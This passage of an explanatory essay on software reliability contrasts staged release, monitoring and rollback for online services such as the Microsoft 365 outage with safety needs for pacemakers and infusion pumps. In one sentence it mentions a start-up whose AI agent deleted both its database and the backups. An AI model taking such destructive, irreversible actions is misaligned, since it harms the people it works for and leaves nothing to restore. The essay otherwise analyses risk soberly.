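Woodruff and Roda both treat the outages as a warning about AI, arguing that companies are producing changes faster than people can check them. The outages are good evidence that existing checks miss serious faults. Microsoft's load tests, for example, would have missed the same fault whoever had written it. But the outages don't show that AI-written changes fail more often, and Woodruff concedes that nobody can trace any of the November outages to an AI-written change.

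### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Operators of online services expect some faults to escape and try to limit the harm they do. They combine a few methods:

| Method | How it limits harm | What engineers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Only a small share of users get the new version at first | Failures on the new version compared with the old one |
| Monitoring | Engineers learn of a problem sooner | Symptoms such as error rates and response times |
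| Automatic rollback | The old version returns without waiting for a person | Whether a symptom has passed a set limit, and how long recovery takes |

Together they can greatly reduce harm. A fault that reaches 1% of users for ten minutes does 1/14,400 of the harm it would do if it reached everyone for a day.

Suppose an online service handles 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 normally fails. Its operator installs a new version on 1% of the servers, which handle about 4,200 requests in an hour. If a fault in the new version makes another 1 in 100 requests fail, the operator will see about 46 failures in that hour instead of four, and a program can restore the old version automatically.

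A rarer fault is much harder to detect. If it affects 1 in 10,000 requests, running the new version on 1% of the servers for a full day produces about 110 failures instead of 100. That number normally varies by about ten from day to day, so the new version will probably pass. After full release, the fault will cause about 1,000 more failures a day.

Staged release also tests the new version only under the conditions that occur during each stage. Microsoft introduced its July correction gradually over several weeks and saw no problems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A small first stage also can't reproduce a failure that spreads from server to server. If 1% of the servers freeze, the others get only about 1% more traffic. But when most servers have the same fault, each one that freezes adds traffic to the others and makes them more likely to freeze.

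The first stage of a release must also be unable to harm the rest of the system. The FAA was also replacing its routers gradually, and only 69 of more than 3,600 planned new routers (about 2%) were in operation. One installation still disrupted most of the country's control centres because the network passed on the flood of messages. Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller zones so that a failure in one affects fewer users, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

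Monitoring can reveal that something is wrong long before anyone knows why. Microsoft's engineers received an alert as the outage began, but they needed three hours to establish that servers were failing under normal traffic, and about eight to find that competing processes were blocking connections. Monitoring also depends on visible symptoms. A program that counts errors can miss a website charging the wrong price if the site produces no error message.

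Rollback works best soon after a release, when the newest change is the most likely cause of a fault and nothing else depends on it. The fault behind Microsoft's outage was more than three months old. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* quotes Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for Microsoft 365, as writing that the usual methods were "unable to quickly revert the change". These methods included feature flags, which are switches that turn new code off without a new release. Engineers had to build an update that restored the old code, then take servers out of service, restart them, install the update and restart them again. About 15 hours passed before they had reversed the change on part of the gateway.

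Agents could make late rollbacks harder. If an agent merges 1,000 changes a month, engineers looking for a three-month-old fault must consider about 3,000 later changes, some of which may rely on the faulty one. Rollback also requires something to return to, and the start-up whose agent deleted both the database and the backups had nothing to restore.

### Why this suits websites better than pacemakers

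A website's operator can learn from failures because most of them do users little harm. Someone whose page doesn't load can try again. A patient who depends on a pacemaker can lose consciousness after a few seconds without pacing, and a longer failure can kill. No monitoring system can alert an engineer and restore the old software that quickly. The patient may also have to visit a clinic before anyone can replace the software.

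Medical devices also produce evidence far more slowly than online services. Suppose the infusion pump's manufacturer first installs a new version on 100 of its 10,000 pumps, which together run for about 33,000 hours in a month. If the software doesn't fail in that time, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 11,000 hours. To claim less than one failure in 10 million hours with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a failure, which would take 100 pumps about 75 years.

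The manufacturer should still release in stages. If the agent has left the factor of 60 out of the dose formula, it is far better for 100 pumps to have the fault than 10,000. But staged release doesn't make the change any more likely to be correct, and the patients in the first stage bear the risk. An expected fault rate that would be acceptable for the first stage of a website could therefore be far too high for the pump.

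A safer first stage is to run the new dosing code alongside the old code, which still controls the motor, while the pump records every case in which the two versions calculate different flows. With a 600-gram infant, the new version's rounding would appear as a difference of two thirds, and the infant would still get the right dose. This works only for calculations that both versions can perform, so it would not help with the first release of dosing by weight.
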